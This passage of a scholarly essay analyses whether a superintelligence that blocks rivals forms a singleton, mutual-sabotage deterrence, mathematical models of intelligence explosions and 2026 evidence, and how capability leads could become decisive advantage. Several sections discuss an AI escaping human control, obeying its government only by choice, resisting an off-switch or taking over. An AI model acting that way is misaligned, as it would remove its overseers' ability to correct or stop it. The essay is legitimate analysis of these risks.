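Suppose two equally strong superintelligences prevent any others from arising. Neither is a singleton, because each has a rival that could thwart it, and neither has prevented every other superintelligence, since each failed to stop the other. But together they have prevented all others, so the interesting question is whether the pair is a singleton.

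Whether the pair is a singleton depends on how the two make decisions. If each blocks newcomers for its own reasons, they are two agents with a common policy, and they might still fight over control of Mars. If they have a binding procedure that settles their disputes and decides how they treat everyone else, they form one agency in Bostrom's broad sense. Turchin and colleagues mention that AIs may be good at cooperating and may merge, which would make the pair a single agent.

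The survey also includes a larger version, in which many AIs act as a kind of police force and a balance among them prevents any rogue AI from taking over the world. Unlike in the other cases, these AIs block domination and may be quite willing to let new superintelligences exist. If the balance worked, it would prevent a singleton, unless the AIs set up a common authority to manage it.

Tegmark's Libertarian Utopia is a borderline case of a singleton. In it, many superintelligences own most of the computing power, and no other kind of being can challenge them. They have agreed to coordinate under a system whose only rule is to protect private property. They share that rule, but it may not be enough to settle every major dispute among them. Tegmark also wonders why their balance of power should stay stable for millennia when the AIs could merge or the smartest could take over. Superintelligences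 that jointly prevent others could therefore become a singleton later without being one at the start.

### A preventer under human orders

A superintelligence that prevents all others might also take orders from a government. In Tegmark's Enslaved God scenario, humans confine a superintelligence and use it to produce technology and wealth. Its controllers could also tell it to sabotage every rival project, and it would then be unclear whether the superintelligence or its controllers were supreme.

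If the government can redirect the machine or switch it off, the government is the agency at the top. The machine is its instrument, like an army, even though it is cleverer than every minister. The government heads a singleton if it could use the machine to impose the government's will on the rest of the world, even if it has so far used it only to prevent other superintelligences.

A superintelligence that obeys a government may do so only because it chooses to. Similarly, a general who commands every soldier in the country could depose the president, even if he is loyal and never does. If supremacy depends on what the machine would achieve if it tried, then the machine is supreme, and the government is an adviser whose advice it chooses to follow. An outsider might be unable to distinguish this machine from one that has to obey, as long as the government kept giving orders and the machine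 kept following them.

Rendall and colleagues approach the same question through international relations theory, in which "anarchy" means the absence of any authority above states. A state that gained a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace anarchy with hierarchy, and if the superintelligence escaped human control, it might take the top position itself. On this view there is a single authority at the top either way, so doubts about the machine's loyalty may leave it unclear who heads the singleton, but not whether one exists.

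In one exception to this pattern, the machine prevents every other superintelligence, yet there is no singleton. Suppose its builders design it to do nothing but block superintelligences, and a moderately powerful government holds an off-switch that the machine can't disable. The government can't use the machine to tax its neighbours, so it doesn't control the world. The machine isn't supreme either, because the government could shut it down instantly.

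A defender of the four-step argument can answer that the preventer isn't robust, because the government could switch it off and build a superintelligence of its own. But the case still shows how easily a successful preventer could fall short of supremacy. Its makers might even insist on an off-switch to keep it from being supreme.

Human control is unstable in its own ways. Tegmark notes that the people in charge could lose power to a faction, or their aims could drift over a few generations into something horrible. If several groups of humans each controlled a superintelligence, a group that believed its own was stronger would be tempted to strike first. A weaker group would be tempted to take shortcuts in confining its superintelligence, which might then escape.

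### Power until a fixed date

Another preventer might have to give up its power on 1 January 2100. Since a singleton doesn't have to last forever, the deadline doesn't disqualify it.

Whether the machine is supreme before the deadline depends on where the deadline comes from. If it is part of the machine's own goals, the machine is like a king who plans to abdicate, and no one else has power over it in the meantime. If a council of humans could force the machine to hand over power, the council already has power over it, and the deadline only sets the date of the council's next intervention. A timer that the machine cannot remove is a less clear case. The machine's supremacy will end whatever it does, but a timer is not a rival agency, so the machine could still be supreme over everyone until then.

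If power passes in 2100 to a single successor with the same abilities, the world order may be the same singleton with a new leader. If the machine stops and nothing replaces it, it will only have delayed the other superintelligences. Its subjects could spend the 2090s preparing projects that stay just below the forbidden level, then complete them as soon as it stops. To avoid such a race, a preventer would have to ban the preparations as well, which would involve it more in ordinary government.

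### Prevention by mutual sabotage

States might prevent superintelligence without a superintelligence's help. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They do so whether they fear that the state will control the resulting machine or lose control of it, since either outcome threatens their survival.

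*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of escalation. It starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers degrade an AI's training so that the finished product disappoints. If that fails, a state may openly attack a data centre's cooling systems or power supply, and then perhaps bomb the data centre itself. The final steps are wider hostilities and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Because each state can expect this treatment, each holds back, which may produce a stalemate that postpones superintelligence.

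No state is supreme in such a world, because each major state can stop the others' projects. Hendrycks and colleagues call their whole plan the "Multipolar Strategy" and think the standoff undercuts attempts to gain a strategic monopoly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar "Threat of Sabotage" regime as stable only if each side can see enough of what the others are doing and has enough capacity for sabotage. A singleton could not tolerate that arrangement, because its rivals would keep the means to cripple it.

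MAIM weakens step 3 of the four-step argument, though it is not a direct counterexample, because the argument concerns a single agent. Each state in the standoff has something close to a veto over superintelligence, but none of them can tax the others. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, the states have this near-veto because AI projects are much easier to sabotage than to defend. A superintelligent preventer would benefit from the same imbalance. As long as any serious project needs a huge and fragile data centre, stopping it may take little power. If the technology improves enough that someone can build a superintelligence on a few ordinary computers, the preventer will have to search many more places, and its veto will look much more like general control.

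Mutual sabotage may not work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that the threat can deter the main parties only if they already believe in it, and that progress in hardware and algorithms would probably make the regime temporary. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, although clear signs of an intelligence explosion might change that. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades. They suggest that states could stabilise it through inspections and joint off-switches. If those arrangements grew into an authority that could bind every state, the standoff would start to become a singleton by agreement.

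### What prevention must include, and what a singleton can permit

On the ability definition, a superintelligence that prevents all others is a singleton if it meets three conditions at the time in question. It must be able to stop everyone within reach, including its makers, from creating another superintelligence, and to suppress any that already exists. It must be secure against every agent that could destroy or coerce it by other means, such as a nuclear power or someone with an off-switch. And its means must be broad enough that it would succeed if it tried to decide matters such as taxes and territory. On the exercise definition, prevention is never enough by itself, because the superintelligence must actually decide those matters.

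The first condition makes the third likely, since the power to stop every possible attempt to build another superintelligence would reach into almost every part of life. It doesn't make the third certain, particularly while AI projects remain large and fragile. The second condition doesn't follow from the first when an enemy has no interest in superintelligence.

A singleton need not prevent other superintelligences, because a superintelligence could be far beyond any human and still be helpless against a much stronger one. In one scenario described by Turchin and colleagues, the first AI lets others come into existence but limits the danger they pose. In another, the first AI negotiates so well that it resolves all conflicts between other agents.

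A singleton that permitted other superintelligences would still have to stop them from growing to match it or forming an alliance it couldn't defeat. In Bostrom's description, a leading agency could use its technological superiority to stop others from catching up, especially in the areas of technology essential to its security. Such an agency might govern a thousand superintelligences and forbid them only the weapons and computing power they could use to overthrow it.

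## What an intelligence explosion is, and how it differs from exponential growth

Unlike prevention and supremacy, which concern power, an intelligence explosion concerns growth, and writers disagree about how fast that growth must be. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reserves the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time. Most other writers use a weaker definition, which is more useful because hardly anyone expects a real machine to become infinitely capable.

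### Good's argument and its missing premise

Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, but *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* leaves open what principles they would use.

The inference from a better designer to a better machine is fairly safe. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer should be able to improve on their work, if any improvement is possible. A machine might surpass every individual and still not match the thousands of people who spent years building it, but its owners could run many copies, so this shortfall would probably only delay the next machine.

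The step from a better machine to an explosion is much weaker. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better than itself, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine in this series designs a superior successor, as Good supposed, yet none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first. An explosion also requires the gains to be large enough over many generations and to come quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's sentence and object that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input slows the process.

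### Why "exponential" is the wrong word

In most models of an intelligence explosion, the doubling time gets shorter as growth continues, so the growth is faster than exponential, though people often call it exponential. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, like savings at a fixed rate of interest, and it can be quite slow. A quantity that doubles every two years needs twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

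A single equation covers the slower and the faster cases:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is its rate of improvement, and k is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent r determines how strongly current capability speeds up further progress. Doubling A doubles the rate of improvement if r is 1, less than doubles it if r is less than 1, and quadruples it if r is 2.

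The table starts from A = 1 and sets k at 0.693 a year, which makes A double every year when r is 1.

| | After 1 year | After 1.4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| r = ½ | 1.8 | 2.2 | 7.5 |
| r = 1 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 32 |
| r = 2 | 3.3 | 34 | no value |

When r = 0, A grows linearly. When r = ½, A rises faster and faster in absolute terms, but each doubling takes longer than the last, with the first three taking about 1.2, 1.7 and 2.4 years. Growth is exponential only when r = 1.

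With r at 2, the first doubling takes almost nine months, the second a little over four, and the third a little over two. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into 1.44 years. A passes every finite level before then, and the equation gives no value for it afterwards. For most of that time, growth doesn't look very strange. After a year, A is only about 3.3, against 2 for exponential growth, and nearly all the difference comes in the last few months before the 1.44-year point.

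In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls growth "singular" if it passes every finite level before a fixed date. This precise mathematical sense of "singularity" describes a curve. Vinge uses the word for the point at which our models of the world stop working, which is a claim about human foresight.

The economist Charles Jones's model of research gives one account of what r depends on. If AI systems do all the AI research and the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so twice as many achieve less than twice as much. The model represents the gain from extra researchers by a number λ, which is no greater than 1. Researchers also find the easiest ideas first, so later ones take more work, and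 a number β represents this growing difficulty. Under these assumptions, r equals 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular if λ is greater than β, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if β is greater.

This expresses Good's missing premise but doesn't quite model what Good described. Ord points out that A here measures the efficiency of AI software, so the researchers increase in number but not in intelligence. He calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as a rough lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

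### Faster than exponential, but not singular

Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without being singular. In the equation above, any r greater than 1 makes growth singular, but this is an artifact of the equation's form.

His test adds up the time A takes to rise without limit from its starting level. The time for each small gain is the size of the gain divided by the rate of improvement at that level. Growth is singular if the total is finite. With r = 2 and the numbers used above, the total is 1.44 years.

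If A log A replaces kA^r, the rate of improvement still rises more than in proportion to A, so growth eventually overtakes every exponential. But the doubling times add up to infinity, so A is always finite. It grows doubly exponentially, meaning its logarithm grows exponentially. Ord thinks such an equation could describe real research if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number, perhaps because they learned a little from one another. He concedes that the range of equations between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and that duplicated work or scarcer ideas could easily push research out of that range.

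### The time one cycle takes

The range becomes much wider once a model accounts for self-improvement happening in steps. A new AI system can't contribute to research until it is finished. Ord calls the length of one turn of this feedback loop the "generation time".

Suppose each AI system takes exactly one year to produce the next, whose capability equals its own plus the square of its own. Starting from 1, capability runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1806, and passes three million in the fifth year. This is far faster than exponential growth, because the yearly multiplier itself rises from 2 to 3, then 7, then 43. But capability stays finite at every date, because only a finite number of cycles can happen before then and each adds a finite amount.

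If the same rule applied continuously, so that A grew at a rate of A² a year, A would go to infinity after exactly one year. The stepwise series has only reached 2 by then.

Singular growth requires the cycles to get shorter. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case. Computing speeds had been doubling regularly, and he imagined AI systems doing the research that kept this going. Each time computers doubled in speed, the AI researchers would also work twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half as long. If the first doubling took two years, infinitely many would take place within four years, because 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on adds up to 4.

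Ord proves that singular growth requires both that the lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite time and that capability rises without limit as the cycles continue. Cycle lengths can approach zero without adding up to a finite time. If the first cycle takes one year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total grows without limit, though very slowly. Growth is then never singular, even if each cycle multiplies capability enormously. If the total time is finite, adding the same fixed amount of capability each cycle is enough.

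A falling doubling time can therefore be mistaken for the start of a singularity. In the series that adds its own square every year, the doubling time shrinks towards zero because each cycle contains more doublings than the last, but each cycle still takes a year. Ord gives a similar example in which capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If this pattern continued, growth would remain faster than exponential but never reach a singularity.

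Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but he doubts that this alone would improve it very much. Training a new model with better methods takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making equipment could take decades. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* similarly separates a software loop, which has the shortest delays, from loops that improve chip technology and expand chip production. The production loop is the slowest because it requires new factories. If the software loop were too weak to drive an explosion by itself, one could still happen, but it would have to wait for better chips or more of them.

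Ord therefore thinks the normal case for an intelligence explosion, if there is one, is growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach a singularity.

### Why the growth levels off

The singular models are wrong about the end of the process, and the people who use them know it. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes capability will go to infinity. A model can still be useful for part of a process. For example, an exponential curve describes how bacteria multiply in a dish until they begin to run out of food.

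Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses world population to warn against assuming that past growth will continue. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 fitted past growth to a curve that reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

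An intelligence explosion could stop at any of several limits. There may be an upper limit to intelligence, since even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments and couldn't predict every chaotic system. Well below that, there may be a limit to what silicon chips or neural networks can do, or to what a system can learn from the available data. The first self-improving system might also have a defect that stops progress early. Two explosions could therefore stop at very different levels of intelligence, and neither would necessarily produce a machine that is close to all-knowing.

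A minimum generation time would produce a different kind of slowdown. Ord sketches a plausible sequence. At first people do the research and progress is exponential. As AI systems take over, the cycles shorten and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate than in the first phase. Finally, growth slows as capability approaches a ceiling.

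None of this makes the process safe or manageable. If AI researchers made everything happen ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, people would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

### What the number measures

In all these models, A is a number, but researchers have no agreed scale for intelligence. To make one, they would first have to agree on which abilities count and how much to weight each. Even if they could rank every AI system from least to most intelligent, they would not know whether the gap between the tenth and the eleventh was as large as that between the first and the second.

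Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line when measured by Elo rating, the usual measure of players' strength. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, based on the odds that one player beats another, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. Neither description is more correct, so "intelligence is growing exponentially" may have no definite meaning until somebody chooses a scale.

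Singular growth is less sensitive to the choice of measure. If a quantity passes every finite level before a certain date, so does its logarithm. But this only holds between measures that rise without limit together. For example, if an AI system becomes perfectly reliable at a set of tasks, the average time it works on them before making a mistake goes to infinity, while its percentage of correct answers only reaches 100. The system might still be bad at everything else. Ord thinks a popular measure of AI progress, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, has the same weakness.

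### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues against what he calls the singularity hypothesis, that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, causing a fundamental break in history. He is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines might approach the human level, but he disputes the predicted growth in intelligence.

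Thorstad starts with the burden of proof. The hypothesis depends on very fast growth continuing until machines are as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice, and he thinks such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence. He then gives four reasons to expect growth to slow.

Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the research effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that using AI researchers wouldn't change this, because the scarcity of good ideas comes from the problem itself, whoever works on it.

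Bottlenecks are another reason. If nine-tenths of a process can become faster and the rest can't, the whole can become at most ten times faster. Physical constraints also rule out some improvements, since transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

The last reason is that intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found exponential increases in computing power but only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

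Thorstad also examines two attempts to supply what Good left out. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, with only slightly more design ability than an average person, could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

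Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calculates an AI's rate of improvement by dividing the design effort going into it by the difficulty of improving it. If the effort rises in proportion to the machine's intelligence and the difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. To get singular growth, Bostrom supposes that improvement gets easier as the machine becomes more intelligent, which amounts to setting r at 2. He supports this by imagining that capability doubled every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, in line with past progress in computing. Thorstad answers that chip research required far more effort over time, so the history points to increasing difficulty.

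This is a strong criticism of Bostrom's numbers and of Chalmers's single example. The general objections are less decisive. Thorstad is right that new researchers don't make ideas less scarce, but AI progress can multiply the researchers, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of feedback through which automation can outweigh diminishing returns: progress in one field of research helps other fields, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI, complete automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produced a singularity, in the mathematical sense, within six years. The paper finds that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, but Thorstad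 could fairly answer that he doubts it will.

The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they appear, because steady gains in Elo ratings are exponential gains in the odds of winning. That doesn't refute the evidence from weather forecasts or oil reservoirs. And if Thorstad's opponents choose a scale on which progress looks explosive, they have to show that a higher number on it brings a greater ability to design AI systems.

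The burden of proof depends on the size of the claim. For machines to exceed us as we exceed mice, their intelligence would have to rise enormously, and Thorstad's doubts about sustaining growth for that long are reasonable. The claim that AI research will run several times faster than before for a few years is much more modest, and most of his objections barely apply to it.

### The evidence in 2026

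Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether feedback is strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it corresponds to r being greater than 1 at a particular time.

The feedback loop has three links. More research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, and more capable systems add to the research effort. The strength of each link is the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1 per cent. If the product of the three strengths exceeds 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

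They give the first link a strength of about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown roughly threefold a year. They put the second at about 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The third link must then be at least 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is one point ahead of its predecessor.

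There is almost no direct evidence for the third link, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the period since Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. Over that period, Claude models gained 16 points, and surveyed engineers at the company reported being four times as productive. Even if those reports are accurate, productivity rose by only about 9 per cent per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold increase overall. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback is not currently strong enough, though it seems to be strengthening.

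This conclusion depends on uncertain estimates. The threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency is an estimate for one stage of training, and they also list an estimate of tenfold growth for the whole process. Using that figure in their formula and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which is below the 9 per cent they estimate. On the other hand, they think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. With uncertainties this large on both sides, the calculation is more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for determining whether acceleration has begun.

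Most of the other evidence comes from AI companies' reports about themselves. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says that Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before a preview of Claude Code. Cunningham and colleagues cite further figures from Anthropic. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In an April 2026 comparison, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

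These figures are good evidence that AI systems do much more of the work than they used to, but poor evidence of how much faster AI itself is improving. Eight times as many lines of code may not contain eight times as many useful ideas, and the hundredfold rise measures how much OpenAI spends on AI assistance, not how much it benefits. A wider survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

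Progress might also accelerate only briefly. AI systems may be much better at improving some parts of AI development than others. If two necessary steps in training cost the same and AI made one of them free, training would become only twice as efficient. Or progress might be confined to tasks whose results a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics, and do much less for the rest of the economy. Opposition to data centres could also slow progress. Developers cancelled at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition arose.

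Two of the paper's nine authors work for METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems. In a short note, METR (2026), they review the possible bottlenecks and say they find overwhelming evidence for none of them. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Ord is somewhat more sceptical. In a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible.

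Better measurements would help, but no measurement over a few years can settle whether growth is singular. Ord's mathematics shows that this depends on the whole future course of the process, and feedback might strengthen or fade later. He suggests that AI companies should at least report their generation times, since a minimum generation time would rule out a true singularity regardless of the other numbers.

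### What the equations leave out

None of the equations contains a term for the number of agents. In the labour model, total AI labour is computing power multiplied by efficiency, so a million AI researchers working for one company count the same as a million divided among fifty companies in twenty countries, as long as they share what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues note that economic output in their model can represent either a whole country's output or a single firm's revenue.

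The curve with r at 2, which reaches 34 after 1.4 years, could therefore equally describe one machine that nobody else can match or an entire industry in which every firm stays level with the others. Representing a race would require a separate equation for each competitor and some account of how quickly discoveries leak from one to another.

The equations also leave out who is in control. An AI system at level 34 might rule its makers, or it might work for them and stop when they tell it to, and we couldn't tell which from the values of A, k and r.

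## Whether an intelligence explosion must end in a singleton

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom extends the account of runaway growth to include competitors. He makes three separate claims: fast growth widens the front-runner's lead, a wide enough lead is a decisive strategic advantage, and the leader may then use this advantage to disable its rivals and form a singleton.

The claim about growth depends on how long a takeoff lasts compared with the gap between competing projects. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if machines go from the human level to far beyond it in hours, days or weeks, and slow if this takes years or decades. He compares these periods with the gaps between the United States and the Soviet Union in six technology races: about 49 months for the atomic bomb, 36 for the hydrogen bomb, four for satellites, one for human spaceflight, four for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles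 with several independently aimed warheads. If AI projects are similarly spaced, the first would probably finish a fast takeoff before the second began, but several would go through a slow takeoff together.

Bostrom also describes a takeoff that lasts a year, in which the leader starts six months ahead. Each project takes nine months to reach the "crossover", where the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader gets there three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. But unless something stops the rival, it will also reach strong superintelligence six months after the leader.

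### What growth alone does to a lead

If a follower reaches each level of capability L months after the leader, the leader's capability divided by the follower's is the factor by which the leader has grown in the past L months. This ratio stays constant if the leader's percentage growth rate is steady, rises if that rate increases, and falls if it decreases.

If capability doubles every D months and the follower is L months behind, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower. If both D and L are four months, the leader is always twice as capable, even as the difference between them grows from one unit, when they stand at 2 and 1, to a thousand, when they stand at 2,000 and 1,000.

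If two developers' AI capabilities grow exponentially at the same rate, the difference between them widens but the ratio stays constant. For the follower to fall further behind in relative terms, growth has to be faster than exponential. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first developer of superintelligence to gain overwhelming power. On this view, once AI systems do the research, progress compounds exponentially and any gap can only grow, which is true only of the difference in capability.

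Hyperbolic growth, the case with r = 2, meets that condition. Capability is then inversely proportional to the time left before the model's singular date. A follower L months behind has L more months left than the leader, so the leader's capability is 1 + L/(time left for the leader) times the follower's. The table uses a lag of four months and sets the leader's capability to 1 at twelve months before the singular date. In the last row, growth has stopped at a ceiling of 120.

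| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months before the leader's singular date | 1 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 4 months before | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 month before | 12 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 3 days before, when the leader reaches the ceiling | 120 | 2.9 | 41 |
| 4 months after that | 120 | 120 | 1 |

The leader is at least five times as capable as the follower for about four and a half months, and for most of that time the leader has already stopped growing. The follower then catches up to the same level.

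The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's can rise even when growth isn't singular. In the series where capability increases each year by its own square, a follower one year behind starts with half the leader's capability and has one forty-third of it three years later. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The derivation supports his warning as long as growth keeps accelerating.

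But growth by itself gives the leader at most a temporary lead. For the lead to last, the leader must stop the follower or use the time to acquire something the follower can't later match, such as most of the world's chip factories. Two equally intelligent systems would still be very unequal if one ran on a thousand times as many computers. The follower might also end up ahead if a flaw in the leader's design limited it to a lower level of intelligence.

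### Copying, theft and secrecy

A real follower can copy the leader, which shortens the lag. Bostrom recognises that imitation helps followers catch up, but he doubts that it always helps more as the lead grows. He compares the follower to a racing cyclist who has fallen too far behind for the riders ahead to shelter him from the wind. A follower that is far behind may be unable to use the leader's latest ideas because it lacks the earlier ones they build on.

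Secrecy can also preserve a lead for a long time. China kept its monopoly on silk production for more than two thousand years and made revealing the technique punishable by death. Bostrom thinks an AI system might keep secrets better than a human organisation, because its parts need not have interests of their own. A competitor would have no disgruntled employees to bribe.

That advantage doesn't protect the system from theft. *Against racing to AGI* reports that current cybersecurity can't prevent states from stealing AI models, and some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. The atomic bomb is a reason for some caution about that view, since the Soviet Union had spies inside the American project and still needed four more years to build its own. But someone who steals a bomb design still has to do nearly all the building, whereas someone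 who steals an AI model and has enough chips could run it at once. Theft would therefore probably close a gap in AI much faster.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. With a four-month doubling time, that lag would be a factor of two. Any competitor with enough chips can start from an open model, so it need not fall further than that behind the best public systems. A company that kept its strongest system secret could have a longer lead than such comparisons show.

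Some developers have predicted much more durable leads. Amadori's survey quotes an Anthropic pitch deck claiming that the companies that train the best models of 2025 and 2026 will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. A four-month lag doesn't look like the start of such a separation, but it doesn't refute a prediction about later cycles. The derivation suggests that even on a hyperbolic path, a leader with a four-month lead would be only a third more capable than its rival one year before the singular date.

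### Hanson's case for shared growth

Hanson expects growth to be shared among many parties because he thinks most progress consists of many small advances by people and firms that depend on one another's work. He also thinks an AI system's abilities come mostly from a large stock of particular skills and knowledge, so there is probably no master insight that one team could find and keep to itself. A project that shut itself off would keep its own advances but lose the benefit of everyone else's, and a world that kept trading should soon outgrow it.

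Much of the support for this argument comes from history. Farming and industry each made the human economy grow far faster, and neither put a single village or firm in charge of the world. New ways of life have also spread faster over time. Bostrom roughly estimates that humans took tens of thousands of years to spread over most of the globe, while agriculture took thousands, industry hundreds, and information technology decades.

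The leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower, where L is the follower's lag and D is the doubling time. If growth and copying both become ten times faster, L and D both fall to a tenth and the ratio doesn't change. But if the doubling time falls from four months to twelve days while the lag stays at four months, the follower is ten doublings behind and the leader is about a thousand times as capable. Hanson's case therefore needs ideas to spread faster as growth speeds up, and the disagreement is largely about whether they would.

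Trade might do less to spread advances in AI than Hanson's argument suggests. A company can sell the use of an AI system without handing over the system, so its customers may grow rich without learning how to build one. In the industrial age, a few advanced nations divided up most of the world but could not dominate one another. That history is good evidence against a singleton, but it also suggests that a small leading group could dominate everyone else.

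### How a slow takeoff could still produce a dominant project

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepts, for the sake of argument, Paul Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. Even then, he sees at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

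Opponents often object that such a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answers with a model in which every project can use all public innovations plus its own secret ones. Suppose the leader makes ten secret discoveries a month and each of nine rivals makes nine. Together the rivals make 81, but none can use the others' secrets, so the leader always has more innovations to use than any rival.

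In this form the model gives the leader only a modest advantage. After a year the leader has 120 secrets and each rival has 108, and that ratio never changes. Counting public innovations as well brings the ratio closer to one. Kokotajlo gets a widening gap by assuming that each innovation also speeds up later research. The nine rivals could overtake the leader by forming a coalition and pooling their secrets, which would give them 972. He thinks such a coalition would be hard to run because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face, and that a successful one would count as just another project. The point about face-to-face talk was more persuasive in 2019. If AI systems do the research, much of what they learn will be in files that allies can exchange.

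Kokotajlo's main argument is that leaks won't speed up as much as research does. The people guarding the secrets will still be humans in ordinary companies and governments, so a project might keep its secrets for as many months as it can today, and each of those months would contain far more progress. Investors already support AI companies through years of losses, so the project would have little reason to sell its discoveries early. He says he isn't very confident about leaks, and AI could also help spies.

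To estimate how large a lead would be decisive, Kokotajlo borrows Elo ratings from chess, where a 400-point advantage means winning about nine times in ten. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had roughly that advantage over the entire world of 1910. So a lead of about thirty years would have been enough during the industrial era, and three years would be enough if everything happened ten times faster.

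He then describes a future in which the leading project is only six months ahead, and equates this with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress. But at ten to a hundred times the historical speed, six months corresponds to only five to fifty years. To reach his thirty-year threshold, progress would have to be sixty times faster than in the Industrial Revolution with a six-month lead, or ninety times faster with a four-month lead. Both speeds are towards the top of the range he was asked to accept.

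The comparison also involves a whole country sent back in time with its factories and trained pilots, whereas an AI project that is four months ahead may have only better designs. If software progress speeds up a hundredfold but construction doesn't, the project's designs could be decades ahead while it has hardly any new weapons.

### From a capability lead to power over everyone

The lag between AI models measures only how far apart they are on tests. How many copies each side can run, who owns the factories and whose soldiers obey orders might each matter more than a few months of progress. *Against racing to AGI* considers the possibility that AI brings important military gains but military strength still depends mainly on having many weapons, such as drones. In that case, a side with very advanced AI might defeat rivals with today's AI but fail against rivals only slightly behind.

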